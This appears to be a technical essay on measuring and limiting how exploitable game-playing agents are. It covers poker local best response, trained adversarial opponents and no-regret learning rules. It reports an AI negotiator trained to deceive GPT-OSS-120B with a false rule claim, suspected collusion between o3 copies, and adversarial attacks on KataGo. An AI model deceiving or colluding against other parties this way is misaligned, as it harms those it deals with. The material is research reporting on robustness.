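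*Search in Imperfect Information Games* (Schmid, 2021) describes the calculation for games with several moves as one pass through the tree of possible positions, working backwards from the final ones. The pass averages the values of the next positions where the frozen agent moves, weighted by the agent's probabilities. It keeps the opponent's best option where the opponent moves. If the game has hidden cards, the opponent must make the same choice in all positions it can't tell apart, so the calculation also weights those positions by how likely the agent's earlier play makes them.

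This pass has to cover the whole game. Leduc hold'em, a poker game with six cards, has only 936 decision points, or distinct situations in which a player might have to act, according to *StratFormer* (2026). *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) reports that a computer can find an exact best response there in 30 microseconds. Limit Texas hold'em for two players has about 10^14 decision points, which is barely manageable. In the no-limit game, where players can bet any number of their chips, there are around 10^160, too many for any computer to visit.

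Some researchers therefore still test on games small enough that exploitability can be computed exactly. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) does this because an agent can score well against a fixed set of opponents by exploiting their quirks and still be easy to exploit itself. In larger games, an agent has to approximate its exploitability.

### Local best response

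Until 2016, developers of no-limit poker programs could compare them only by having them play each other. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Eqilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, introduced local best response, which takes less computation than the full exploitability calculation it substitutes for.

In two-player no-limit hold'em, one player puts in a forced bet called the big blind, and the other puts in half as much. Each gets two private cards, and five shared cards appear over four rounds of betting. A player can fold and give up the pot, call by matching the other's bet, or raise. Researchers measure win rates in thousandths of a big blind per game (mbb/g), where a game is one hand.

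In local best response, a tester plays ordinary hands against the frozen program and tracks the program's range, which is the probability that it holds each possible pair of private cards. There are 1,326 pairs, and at the start all pairs that don't include the tester's own cards are equally likely. After each action by the program, the tester looks up how often the program would take that action with each pair and updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule. Suppose, for simplicity, that the program's hand is equally likely to be strong, middling or weak, and that it raises with these hands 90%, 30% and 30% of the time. After a raise, the probabilities are 60%, 20% and 20%.

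The tester then compares its possible actions by looking one action ahead. It assumes the program may fold in reply, but that otherwise nobody bets again and both players show their cards at the end. Suppose the pot holds 10 chips, the tester has no bet to match, and it would win 40% of the time if the betting stopped. Checking (passing without a bet) is then worth 4 chips. Now suppose that if the tester bets 10, the program folds half the time, and the tester beats the remaining hands 30% of the time. The bet is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (0.3 × 20 − 0.7 × 10) = 4.5 chips, so the tester bets. If every other option is worth less than 0, it folds.

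These assumptions are crude, but the tester always plays legal poker, so it can't win more on average than a best response would. Its average winnings are therefore a lower bound on the program's exploitability.

The lower bound from local best response can be loose. With the usual stacks of 200 big blinds, a program that always calls is exploitable for about 50 big blinds a game. Local best response won 34 from it when allowed to bet in every round, and 49 when Lisý and Bowling let it bet only in the last two. When it could bet earlier, it bet everything as soon as it was a slight favourite, before seeing the later cards. A true best response could not win more by having fewer options.

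The table shows how much local best response won, in mbb/g, under three sets of options. The four actions are fold, call, a bet the size of the pot, and a bet of all remaining chips. Schmid reports the DeepStack results, and the others come from Lisý and Bowling.

| Program tested | Fold or call only | Four actions, last two rounds | 56 bet sizes, last two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2014 | 721 | 3,852 | 4,675 |
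| Slumbot 2016 | 522 | 4,020 | 3,763 |
| Act1 2016 | 407 | 2,597 | 3,302 |
| Full-card program | −424 | −536 | 2,403 |
| DeepStack | −428 | −383 | −775 |

A player that folds every hand loses 750 mbb/g, because it alternately gives up a big blind and a small one. The top three rows are competition programs. Lisý and Bowling concluded with 97.5% confidence that each was exploitable for more than 3,180 mbb/g. Against the opponent that exploited it most, each program would have lost less than a quarter as much by folding every hand.

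The competition programs treated similar hands as identical so that the game would be small enough to solve. Lisý and Bowling attribute much of the programs' losses to this shortcut, since the tester won hundreds of mbb/g even when it could only fold or call. The full-card program kept all hands distinct but planned for only four actions. When the tester used just those four, it lost 536 mbb/g, although an exact best response would have won 90. When it could use other bet sizes, it won 2,403. An owner who ran only the four-action test would have seen the program beat its tester and missed that it could lose more than two big blinds a game.

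DeepStack, which recalculated its strategy at each decision, lost nothing to local best response under any of the options tried. In late 2016, it also beat professional players by an estimated 486 mbb/g over 44,852 games. The evidence that DeepStack is hard to exploit is stronger than the full-card program's was when tested with only four actions, because local best response also tried 56 bet sizes against DeepStack. But local best response still looked only one action ahead, so a cleverer opponent might have found a weakness.

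Li, Xu and colleagues (2020) reported in *OpenHoldem* that local best response lost 336 mbb/g to their poker program. They accepted that this didn't prove the program flawless, but took it as a sign of low exploitability. It seems to have been a weak sign, because the full-card program had beaten local best response by more and still had a large weakness.

### Training an opponent

Local best response relies on rules of thumb about poker. A more general method is to train an opponent by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn more reward. Once the agent's strategy is frozen, the agent is part of the opponent's environment, so finding a best response is a single-player problem.

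Timbers and colleagues combined this kind of training with a search through possible continuations. A neural network picks out promising moves and estimates how good the resulting positions are. The search takes the frozen agent's replies from its actual strategy and draws any hidden cards with the probabilities implied by that agent's play. The network then trains on the results of the search and finished games, so later searches start from better moves and estimates.

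In Leduc hold'em and a small version of liar's dice, where exploitability can be computed exactly, the trained opponents found between 86% and 97% of it. In a larger form of Texas hold'em, they found 99% of what a best response could win from a player that moved at random, while local best response found 65%. Against a player that always called, the trained opponent found 69% and local best response found 99%, because local best response's assumption about future play happened to be exactly right. The two methods miss different weaknesses, so an agent should run both if it can and use the larger figure.

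A trained opponent can also fail to find any weakness. Timbers and colleagues trained a chess program and tested their method against it at several stages. The method learned to beat an early version but found nothing against later ones. They think this was because it never won a game and so had nothing to learn from. The final chess program still had weaknesses that an existing program could exploit, since it could beat the chess engine Stockfish at level 5 but not at higher levels.

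### What happened to KataGo

The best-known use of trained opponents is the attack on the Go program KataGo in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023). The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't read its weights. They trained an opponent from scratch against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with weak early versions so that the opponent would win often enough to learn.

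Wang and colleagues' first successful opponent took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo wasn't searching ahead. They then gave KataGo a rule against passing too early, and the same opponent lost all 1,000 games.

Repeating the training against the repaired program produced an opponent that exploited a different weakness. It led KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captured the ring. Training this opponent took about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, already a superhuman setting. With 10 million positions per move, which can take over an hour, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at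 above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the move before it, so an agent's confidence during a game cannot replace an audit.

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began adding ring positions to its training. The original attacker's win rate eventually fell close to zero, and it won none of 50 games against one version that searched only lightly. After more training, the attacker used a slightly different ring to win 47% of 400 games against that version when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested a version from the end of 2023 that had received more than twice as much of this defensive training. A new attacker won 91% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move. It didn't use rings, but got KataGo to keep giving away two stones. This worked less well when KataGo searched further.

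An agent that repairs a weakness should train a new opponent against the repaired version, because beating the old attacker shows only that the old attack no longer works.

It is also useful to record how much training it takes to find a winning line, as Timbers and colleagues suggest. Exploitability alone doesn't show this. In Go, any program that a perfect player can always beat has the same exploitability, whether it loses to one obscure trick or resigns on the first move. Measured by training, the defences did help, because the later attack on KataGo needed more computing for each percentage point of win rate. But an attack that takes a lot of computing to find can still be easy to repeat. One of Wang's co-authors, an expert Go player, learned the ring attack from game records and used it without a computer's help to win over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

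### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent agents still do badly in these tests. In *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), opponents trained against frozen agents in the fighting video game Street Fighter won 91 to 96% of their matches. Some of the losing agents came from league training, where an agent practises against a varied population of opponents to reduce its weaknesses.

A program called Solly did better at Liar's Poker. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025) trained it on a small version in which each player gets three hidden digits from 1 to 3. Players take turns making higher bids on how often a digit appears across all hands, until everyone else challenges the last bid. The bidder then wins 1 unit from each other player if the bid was right and loses 1 unit to each if it was wrong.

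Dewey and colleagues froze Solly at different points in its training and trained opponents against each version. In the three-player game, each trained opponent played against two copies of Solly, winning about 1 unit a round against a very early version but only about 0.25 against later ones. Winning every round with a successful bid would have earned 2 units a round. In the two-player game, Solly won 44% of 1,000 hands against the trained opponent and lost 12 units per hundred hands, with a standard error of 3. A trained opponent with a larger network found no better exploit, but Dewey and colleagues still describe their figures as lower bounds.

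The three-player figure doesn't account for the danger that opponents collude. When Solly played two copies of OpenAI's o3 language model, one copy won 15 units per hundred rounds, the other lost 12 and Solly lost 3. Dewey and colleagues suspect a subtle form of collusion, because the copies reasoned alike and each one's bids revealed its digits to the other. To find what it can guarantee itself against several opponents, an agent has to treat them as a single opponent that controls all their moves. Training one opponent against copies of the agent doesn't test for collusion.

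Foster's estimates of 4 to 14% for language models came from a game with two choices per player. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained an opponent in a richer game with conversation. Two agents divide coins over several rounds. Each gets a private rock, paper or scissors hand, and the one with the winning hand values each coin at 10 while the other values it at 1. They exchange messages and then say how many coins they want. If they ask for more coins than there are, the game divides the coins in proportion to their requests.

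The trained opponent was a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, and the frozen agent was OpenAI's much larger GPT-OSS-120B. After about 50 training steps, the small model began to earn more at the large one's expense. One trick was to claim that scissors beat rock and that it therefore valued the coins more. The large model accepted this and asked for less. A single training run against GPT-5 nano showed a similar pattern. Both OpenAI models were set to low reasoning effort, so more careful or more recent models may be harder to exploit.

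Piche and colleagues also trained agents with a method that accounts for how an agent's moves affect its opponent's later behaviour. These agents learned something like Tit-for-Tat. New opponents trained to exploit them failed and learned to cooperate instead. The method is unreliable, though, since two of eight training runs ended with greedy agents.

The coin game is general-sum, so an opponent trained to maximize its own reward isn't trying to minimize the agent's and may do much less harm than it could. To estimate its guaranteed reward, an agent should train an opponent whose reward is the agent's loss. The test that Piche and colleagues used is more realistic if the agent expects a merely selfish opponent, but it doesn't measure the risk from one that would give up some of its own reward to harm the agent.

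### Why a winning record says little

Match results measure how an agent does against the opponents it happened to meet. In an example from Li and colleagues, a rock-paper-scissors player that picks each option with equal probability breaks even on average with one that always plays rock, even though the first player's exploitability is 0 and the second's is 1.

The poker results show the same thing on a larger scale. Slumbot and Act1 came second and third in the 2016 computer poker competition, and every match among the top three had a margin of less than 24 mbb/g. Slumbot and Act1 were each exploitable for over a hundred times that amount. Slumbot beat Act1 head to head, although local best response won more from Slumbot than from Act1.

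A strong opponent may fail to expose a weak agent because it plays safely and doesn't look for mistakes. Timbers and colleagues had a nearly unexploitable program play Leduc hold'em against a poor one. It won only about 30% of what a best response could have won. Solly's record was similarly uninformative. It won 48% of 100 hands against elite human players, and its small loss was well within the margin of error. Those hundred hands would have given its owner little warning of the trained opponent. (How many games it takes to notice such a loss is a separate question.)

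### The result applies only to the frozen copy

An audit can go out of date when the agent changes. Wang and colleagues found that an attack on KataGo often failed against versions from other stages of its training, which seemed to have weaknesses of their own. An owner who retrains an agent needs to audit it again.

If the agent learns while it plays, even a fresh audit can understate how exploitable it is. Suppose an agent chooses evenly among rock, paper and scissors, except that after seeing the same move three times in a row it plays whatever beats that move. A copy frozen at the start has exploitability 0. But an opponent can repeat the sequence rock, rock, rock, scissors. It breaks even on average in the first three rounds, then wins the fourth because the agent plays paper. The opponent gains an average of 0.25 a round, and could do better with a different sequence.

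To catch this, the audit has to cover the agent's whole rule for responding to past play. Schmid proposes a standard called soundness for agents that carry information from one game to the next. Against any opponent and over any number of games, a sound agent does at least as well on average as it would by following an equilibrium strategy. An exact check must include every possible history, and the number of histories grows exponentially with the number of games. Ten rounds of rock-paper-scissors have 9^10, or about 3.5 billion. Testers can instead train an opponent over whole sequences of games, with the agent's learning left on, but this again gives only a lower bound on how exploitable the agent is.

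A test of how exploitable a language model is should give the model the same conversation history it will have in real play. Even if its weights never change, the model can adapt to whatever remains in that history.

### Using the figure to decide

In a zero-sum game, let V be the game's value to the agent and e the largest exploitability that any test has found. The agent's current strategy can guarantee at most V − e. If this is below the outside option w, the agent shouldn't use that strategy against an opponent that might find the weakness. If V − e is above w, the agent still can't be sure that playing is safe, because its true exploitability may be higher than e.

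Suppose someone offers the 40/30/30 player 0.05 a round to play rock-paper-scissors. The value of the game is now 0.05, but the player can count on an average of only 0.05 − 0.1 = −0.05 a round, so it should refuse if it can't change its strategy. In a small game, measuring exploitability often also shows how to fix the strategy. If this player can switch to choosing each move with equal probability, it secures an average of 0.05 a round and should accept.

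In a large game, the agent may be unable to fix its weaknesses and must instead judge which opponent it is facing. In the two-player game, Solly won about 0.19 units a hand from the language model GPT-4.1 and lost about 0.12 to the trained opponent. Suppose its next opponent resembles GPT-4.1 with probability b and otherwise resembles the trained opponent. Playing is then better than staying out when 0.19b − 0.12(1 − b) is above 0, which requires b to be above about 39%. If a true best response would win twice as much as the trained opponent did, the threshold rises to 56%. Because the measured loss is only a lower bound on what a best response could win, the agent should treat 39% as the minimum confidence it needs to play.

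The agent should also consider whether the opponent could have run the same search for exploits. An opponent with a copy of the agent can train against it in private, and one without a copy may be able to use an attack that somebody else found. If the agent runs on a public model, a small audit that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that the agent is safe against an opponent that has the compute to run a much larger one.

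## Choose a learning rule, and know what its guarantee leaves out

An agent that does not know its secure strategy, or suspects a weakness that no audit has found, can use a learning rule to adjust its play during the game. A learning rule is a procedure that uses the results so far to set the probabilities with which the agent should choose its next action. Some learning rules are proven to do nearly as well as the best single action would have done, whoever the opponent is. This limits what a predictor can take from the agent, but the comparison ignores how the predictor would have behaved if the agent had played differently.

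### External regret

External regret is the gap between what the agent earned and what the best single action would have earned against the same moves by the opponent. Suppose that over 10,000 rounds of rock-paper-scissors, with 1 unit at stake in each round, the opponent played paper 4,000 times and rock and scissors 3,000 times each. An agent that always played scissors would have gained 4,000 − 3,000 = 1,000. If the agent lost 200, its external regret is 1,200.

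A no-regret rule has external regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, so regret per round shrinks towards zero. The obvious rule, Follow the Leader, is to play whichever action would have earned the most so far. It is optimal when payoffs are drawn independently from one unchanging distribution (Hartline, 2026, *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*), but it fails completely against an opponent that works against the agent.

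Every other deterministic rule fails too. An opponent that knows the rule wins every round of matching pennies, so the agent loses T units over T rounds. Heads and tails have opposite payoffs in each round, so either always playing heads or always playing tails would have at least broken even. The agent's external regret therefore averages at least 1 unit per round, however long it plays.

A no-regret rule therefore has to randomize. Hartline describes a version of Follow the Leader that adds a random bonus to each action's score. If the agent draws the bonuses once, before the game, the guarantee covers only opponents that fixed their moves in advance. For the guarantee to cover opponents that react, the agent has to draw new bonuses every round.

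### Hedge

The standard no-regret rule is Hedge, also known as multiplicative weights. It gives each action a weight of e^(−ηL), where L is the total loss so far if the agent had played that action in every round, and η, the learning rate, is a small positive number. The agent picks each action with a probability proportional to its weight. Losses have to lie between 0 and 1, so in rock-paper-scissors a win counts as 0, a tie as 0.5 and a defeat as 1.

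Suppose η is 0.03 and the opponent plays paper for the first hundred rounds. Rock would have lost 100, paper 50 and scissors 0, which makes their weights about 0.05, 0.22 and 1. The agent now plays rock 4% of the time, paper 18% and scissors 79%, and its expected winnings so far are about 42 units. A predictor that knows the rule can compute these probabilities, switch to rock and win an average of 0.61 in the next round. If the predictor keeps playing rock, the weights shift towards paper and its advantage disappears.

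The proof of Hedge's guarantee follows the sum of the weights, W, which starts at n if there are n actions. If the agent's expected loss in a round is ℓ, a standard inequality (Hoeffding's lemma) shows that the round multiplies W by at most e^(−ηℓ + η²/8). After T rounds in which the agent's expected losses add up to A, W is at most n × e^(−ηA + η²T/8). But W is also at least the weight of the best action, e^(−ηB), where B is that action's total loss. It follows that

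A − B ≤ (ln n)/η + ηT/8.

With η = √(8 ln n / T), the right-hand side equals √(T ln n / 2), the bound that *Modifying Squint for Prediction with Expert Advice in a Changing Environment* (2022) gives for Hedge. For T = 10,000 and n = 3, the learning rate is about 0.03 and the external regret is at most about 74, or 0.0074 a round. In rock-paper-scissors, the gap between winning and losing is 2 units rather than 1, so the bound in money doubles to about 148 units, or 0.015 a round.

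The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) first proves a bound twice as large and leaves the tighter one as an exercise. According to *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (2018), no rule can improve on the bound's growth rate. That paper also gives a version for an agent that doesn't know how long it will play, which is likely if it may leave early. Its learning rate in round t is 2√(ln n / t), and its regret after any number of rounds T is at most √(T ln n), or about 105 in the example.

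To use Hedge, an agent has to know what every action would have earned. In matching pennies or rock-paper-scissors, it can work this out from the opponent's move. An agent that sees only its own payoff faces a bandit problem, and can use EXP3, a variant of Hedge. EXP3 sometimes tries actions at random. It also divides each payoff by the probability of choosing the action that produced it, so that its estimates for rarely tried actions are right on average. Hartline quotes a bound for EXP3 of 2.63 × √(n ln n / T) a round, which is 0.048 in the example, more than six times Hedge's bound.

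### Why a better predictor can't ruin the agent

An agent that uses a no-regret rule ends up with an average payoff of at least its security value, v, or very close to it. The proof takes three steps:

1. The secure strategy has an expected payoff of at least v against any move. Against the T moves that the opponent actually made, it would therefore have earned at least Tv.
2. The secure strategy is a mixture of single actions, so its total is a weighted average of what those actions would have earned. The best single action would therefore also have earned at least Tv.
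3. The agent's expected total is at most R below that of the best single action, where R is the regret bound. Its average payoff is therefore at least v − R/T, and R/T shrinks towards zero.

The argument holds however the opponent chooses its moves, as long as it cannot foresee the agent's next random draw. It could fix its moves in advance, or choose each one after studying the agent's code and every past round. Peng and Rubinstein (2023), in *Near Optimal Memory-Regret Tradeoff for Online Learning*, consider this protection against adaptive opponents crucial to the rule's use in game theory. *Adaptive Game Playing Using Multiplicative Weights* derives a simple proof of von Neumann's theorem from a guarantee of this kind.

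If a predictor correctly guesses a habitual player's choice in 60% of 10,000 rounds of matching pennies, the player loses 2,000 units. An agent using Hedge loses at most 118 on average, even if the predictor knows its exact probabilities in every round. Flipping a fair coin would break even on average against any opponent, including one who always shows heads, against whom Hedge would win at least 9,882 units on average.

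The regret bound also affects whether a short game is worth accepting. An agent that plays each move with equal probability can safely accept the earlier offer of 0.05 a round to play rock-paper-scissors, however long the game lasts. With Hedge, the guarantee is 0.05 − 2 × √(ln 3 / 2T) a round, which is positive only if the game lasts about 880 rounds or more.

An agent can use Hedge without knowing the secure strategy, but it must keep a score for every option, which limits Hedge's use in games too big to solve. The regret bound grows slowly with the number of options, and with a million options it is still only 0.026 a round over 10,000 rounds. But Peng and Rubinstein prove that any rule with vanishing regret against an adaptive opponent needs memory that grows at least roughly with the square root of the number of options. Go has astronomically many complete strategies, so an agent can't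 treat each one as an option.

### What external regret holds fixed

External regret compares the agent with a player that made other moves while the opponent behaved the same way. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, point out that no such player could exist if the opponent reacts to what it sees. They also show that a rule can keep its external regret low by making the alternatives look bad. Suppose the opponent responds to one action by making every action lose 1 in the next round. An agent that keeps repeating this action has almost no external regret, because after the first round every other action would have lost just as much.

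Arora and colleagues therefore argue for policy regret, which compares the agent's result with the result it would have got by playing the best single action throughout, given how the opponent would have responded. If the opponent ignores the agent's moves, policy regret and external regret are equal.

They use a very simple opponent to show how far apart the two can be. The opponent secretly picks the action the agent is most likely to open with. If the agent opens with this action, it loses 1 in every later round, whatever it does. Otherwise it loses nothing.

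If the probability that the agent opens with the hidden action is p, its expected loss over T rounds is p(T − 1). Its external regret is zero, because all actions lose the same amount in any one round. But if it had played any other action from the start, it would have lost nothing, so its policy regret is p(T − 1). With two actions, p is at least one half, so the policy regret over 10,000 rounds is at least about 5,000.

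The agent can't avoid these losses by learning, because it gets its first information only after taking the action that triggers them. With n actions, the most likely first action has a probability of at least 1/n, so an opponent like this exists for every learning rule. This proves the main negative result of the 2012 paper, that no bandit algorithm can guarantee policy regret that grows more slowly than T against an adaptive opponent with unlimited memory. The security-value guarantee still holds but is of little use here, because an opponent that can impose a loss of 1 per round regardless of the agent's action could have done so from the start.

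An opponent that models the learning rule can do something similar without a hidden trigger. Arora and colleagues describe one that runs its own copy of EXP3 and sets each action's loss equal to the probability EXP3 gives that action. EXP3's probabilities drift towards an even mix, so with three actions the agent ends up losing about a third of a unit every round. If the agent had stuck to one action, the copy would have given that action less and less probability, and the loss per round would have fallen towards zero.

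*Towards Minimizing Disappointment in Repeated Games* (Crandall, 2014) uses an opponent with a password to show that no rule can guarantee more than the security value against an unknown opponent. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 1, 4 and 0, this opponent cooperates for a hundred rounds whatever happens. It then cooperates forever if the agent's first hundred moves matched a secret sequence, and otherwise defects forever. An agent that knew the sequence could play it and then defect for 4 a round. An agent that doesn't know it would have to guess one sequence out of 2^100, and ends up with 1 a round.

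### Low regret against Tit-for-Tat

Tit-for-Tat is a natural opponent, and it causes the same problem as hidden triggers and passwords, which may seem contrived. Always cooperating with it earns 3 a round, and always defecting earns about 1.

Defecting earns 1 more than cooperating against any fixed move by the opponent (4 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0). Under external regret, every cooperation therefore counts as a mistake that loses 1. Against Tit-for-Tat, an agent that always cooperates has an external regret of 1 per round, while an agent that always defects has none.

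Hedge follows this comparison. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and the learning rate set for 10,000 rounds, the agent cooperates half the time at first, 36% of the time after 100 rounds, 5% after 500 and 0.3% after 1,000. These figures are the same against every opponent, even Tit-for-Tat, which retaliates, because the advantage of defecting doesn't depend on what the opponent does.

Over the whole game, the agent cooperates about 118 times and averages 1.02 points a round. Its external regret is about 118 points, well within the bound. Its policy regret is about 19,800 points, because it earned only about 10,200 points and would have earned 30,000 by always cooperating. Against Tit-for-Tat, each extra cooperation before the last round adds 1 to external regret and subtracts 2 from policy regret, so no rule can keep both low.

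Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, note that if both players in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma minimize external regret, their average play can only converge to mutual defection. On the paper's payoff scale, each player then gets 0.2 a round, while two Tit-for-Tat players get 0.6 each.

Crandall's simulations suggest that the problem goes beyond the Prisoner's Dilemma. He ran four learning algorithms, including EXP3, in ten games against twelve kinds of opponent, and used a measure similar to policy regret over the first 1,000 rounds. EXP3 did worst against every opponent, partly because he gave the algorithms a long list of strategies to choose from, which slows learning. But against one adaptive opponent in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the algorithms with higher external regret earned substantially more.

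### Playing in blocks

An agent can keep its policy regret low if the opponent has a short memory. Arora and colleagues say that an opponent has memory m if the agent's payoff in a round depends only on the agent's current and previous m actions. Tit-for-Tat has memory 1.

Their method divides the game into blocks of τ rounds, with τ larger than m. At the start of each block, a bandit algorithm such as EXP3 picks an action, and the agent repeats it for the whole block. The agent then gives the algorithm the block's average loss as if the block were a single round. After the first m rounds of a block, the opponent is responding only to the repeated action, so the average mostly reflects how it would treat an agent that always played that action.

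With blocks of 10 rounds against Tit-for-Tat, a block of cooperation averages 3 per round if the agent also cooperated in the previous block, and 2.7 if it defected. A block of defection averages 1.3 after cooperation and 1 after defection. The algorithm now rates cooperation higher because these averages include the opponent's reaction, instead of treating the opponent's moves as fixed.

If the algorithm's external regret over J rounds is at most R(J), the policy regret of the block version is at most

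τ × R(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ.

The first term is the ordinary loss from learning, scaled up because each mistake now lasts a whole block. The middle term covers the m rounds at the start of each block when the opponent may still be reacting to the previous block. The last term covers any rounds left over at the end.

For two actions, Arora and colleagues use the bound √(14J ln 2) on EXP3's regret. With T = 10,000, τ = 10 and m = 1, the three terms are about 985, 1,000 and 10. They total about 2,000 on the 0-to-1 scale, or 8,000 points in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The agent can therefore expect to average at least 2.2 points a round against Tit-for-Tat, compared with 1.02 for Hedge.

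Grouping rounds into blocks slows learning. With the best block length, an algorithm whose external regret grows as T^q has policy regret that grows as T^(1/(2−q)). For EXP3, q is 1/2, so external regret grows as T^(1/2) and policy regret as T^(2/3). To cut regret per round to a tenth, an agent needs 100 times as many rounds for external regret and 1,000 times as many for policy regret.

Similar reasoning works in more complex games. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) considers an opponent that responds to the agent's last m strategies according to a fixed rule. Once the agent has used the same strategy for m episodes in a row, the opponent's response stops changing and the agent can measure the strategy's true value.

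### Why faster learning isn't possible

In 2012, nobody knew whether any method could beat the T^(2/3) rate. *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* (Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir, 2013) showed that none can, using an opponent that adds 1 to the agent's loss each time the agent changes its action.

The construction has two actions whose losses wander up and down together at random, but one action's loss is always lower by T^(−1/3), or about 0.0464 when T is 10,000. An agent that sees only its own losses can't learn which action is better while it stays with one. It has to switch to compare them, and the difference is so small that it needs on the order of T^(2/3) switches, or about 464. Each switch adds one unit to its loss, so the switches add about 464 units. If it makes far fewer, it may well play the worse action for the whole game, which adds 0.0464 × 10,000,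 or again about 464.

Their losses could drift without limit. *Bandits with Switching Costs* (2013) proved a bound with the same growth rate, apart from logarithmic factors, for ordinary bandit problems. *Online learning with graph-structured feedback against adaptive adversaries* (Feng and Loh, 2018) extended that bound to agents that see the loss every action would have incurred, against an opponent that remembers only one round. The opponent applies each action's loss one round late and adds a penalty for switching, so even an agent that sees the current loss of every action learns only about the action it played in the previous round.

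The table shows how fast policy regret must grow against different opponents, ignoring logarithmic factors.

| Opponent | Agent sees every action's payoff | Agent sees only its own payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Fixes its moves in advance | T^(1/2) | T^(1/2) |
| Fixes its moves in advance and charges for switching | T^(1/2) | T^(2/3) |
| Remembers the agent's last m actions | T^(2/3) | T^(2/3) |
| Remembers everything | T | T |

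These results describe growth rates, and the constants can be tiny. At 10,000 rounds, Feng and Loh's theorem guarantees the opponent only about 0.07 units in total. For bandit problems with switching costs, *Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs* (Gan, 2026) gives a method that improves on simple blocks by a logarithmic factor, partly by switching at random times within each block and giving more weight to what the agent observes near a switch.

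### Can an agent rely on a short memory?

An agent facing a predictor can't easily justify assuming that its opponent has a short memory. A software opponent can keep a complete log of the game, and even one that looks only at the previous round can keep punishing a single defection forever. Suppose it cooperates only if both players cooperated in the previous round. If the agent defects once, the opponent defects in the next round, and its own defection then leads it to defect in every round after that. More generally, Liu and colleagues point out that players with a short memory can carry older information forward in their own moves.

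Researchers have tried other restrictions. Liu and colleagues require the influence of older rounds to fade exponentially. *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (2026) lets the opponent remember everything but limits the total size of its reactions. In *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018), Arora, Dinitz and colleagues prove that policy regret stays low if both players use no-regret rules, such as Hedge, that barely respond to the last few moves.

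That last result offers limited reassurance, because two Hedge players in the Prisoner's Dilemma still end up with 1 point a round each. Their policy regret is low only because neither would reward the other for cooperating. A predictor that plans its reactions has no reason to play this way. It may do better by steering a Hedge player, though a rule with low swap regret would resist such steering. An agent also can't confirm any of these restrictions by watching its opponent, because an opponent with a hidden trigger looks harmless until the agent sets it off.

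### Low regret is no reason to have stayed

External regret compares the actions available within the game, and leaving usually isn't one of them. Suppose an agent plays matching pennies with a fair coin for 10,000 rounds, pays a fee of 0.05 a round and faces an opponent that shows heads and tails equally often. It expects to lose 500 units. Its external regret is zero, because always showing heads or always showing tails would have lost the same 500. If the opponent is a strong predictor that would have spotted a constant choice, the agent's policy regret is no higher. It still should have stayed out. (An agent that can sit out single rounds could add that to Hedge's list of actions, so that the regret bound covers it too.)

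In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that should leave can even have lower external regret than one that should stay. Suppose the outside option is worth 2 points a round and the opponent plays Tit-for-Tat. The Hedge player has an external regret of about 0.01 a round but earns 1.02, so it would have done better to leave. An agent that always cooperates has an external regret of 1 a round but earns 3, so it is right to stay.

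Policy regret would at least show the Hedge player that it had missed something, but the agent can't calculate it during the game. As Crandall notes, the calculation depends on how an unknown opponent would have responded to different play, which the agent never sees. The agent can see its own earnings, so it has to compare those with the outside option.

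## Protect a learning rule from an opponent who plans around it

Hedge guarantees an agent roughly its security value, but an opponent that knows the rule can still exploit it by choosing each move partly for its effect on what the agent will do hundreds of rounds later. Researchers call the player that follows a learning rule the learner, and the player that plans around the rule the optimizer.

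They compare the optimizer's earnings with its Stackelberg value, the most it can earn by announcing a mixed strategy and sticking to it while the learner plays a best response. If several responses are equally good for the learner, the definition assumes that the learner picks the one that earns the optimizer the most.

*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) shows that an optimizer can get as close as it likes to its Stackelberg value against any no-regret learner, as long as none of the learner's actions is redundant. (An action is redundant if some mix of the others always does at least as well.) The optimizer repeats its Stackelberg strategy, adjusted slightly so that the reply it wants is strictly the learner's best. A learner that kept choosing anything else would build up regret. The learner can at most stop the optimizer from earning more than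 the Stackelberg value, and Hedge doesn't always do that.

### Leading a learner into lag

Hedge is a mean-based rule. Such a rule keeps a running total of what each action would have earned so far, and rarely picks an action whose total is well behind another's. Formally, if an action's total is more than γT behind another's, the rule picks it with probability at most γ, where T is the number of rounds and γ is a small number that shrinks towards zero as T grows. Common versions of EXP3 and of Follow the Leader with random bonuses are also mean-based.

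An optimizer that knows the learner's payoffs can work out these totals from its own past moves, so it can predict the learner's next move without watching the learner. Private coin tosses don't protect the learner, because the optimizer steers the probabilities and doesn't need to guess how each toss lands.

Deng and colleagues use the following game to show what an optimizer can do with such a forecast. The optimizer's payoff comes first. (They use a payoff that shrinks as the game gets longer where the table has 0.1.)

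| | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Mid | Learner plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimizer plays Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Optimizer plays Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

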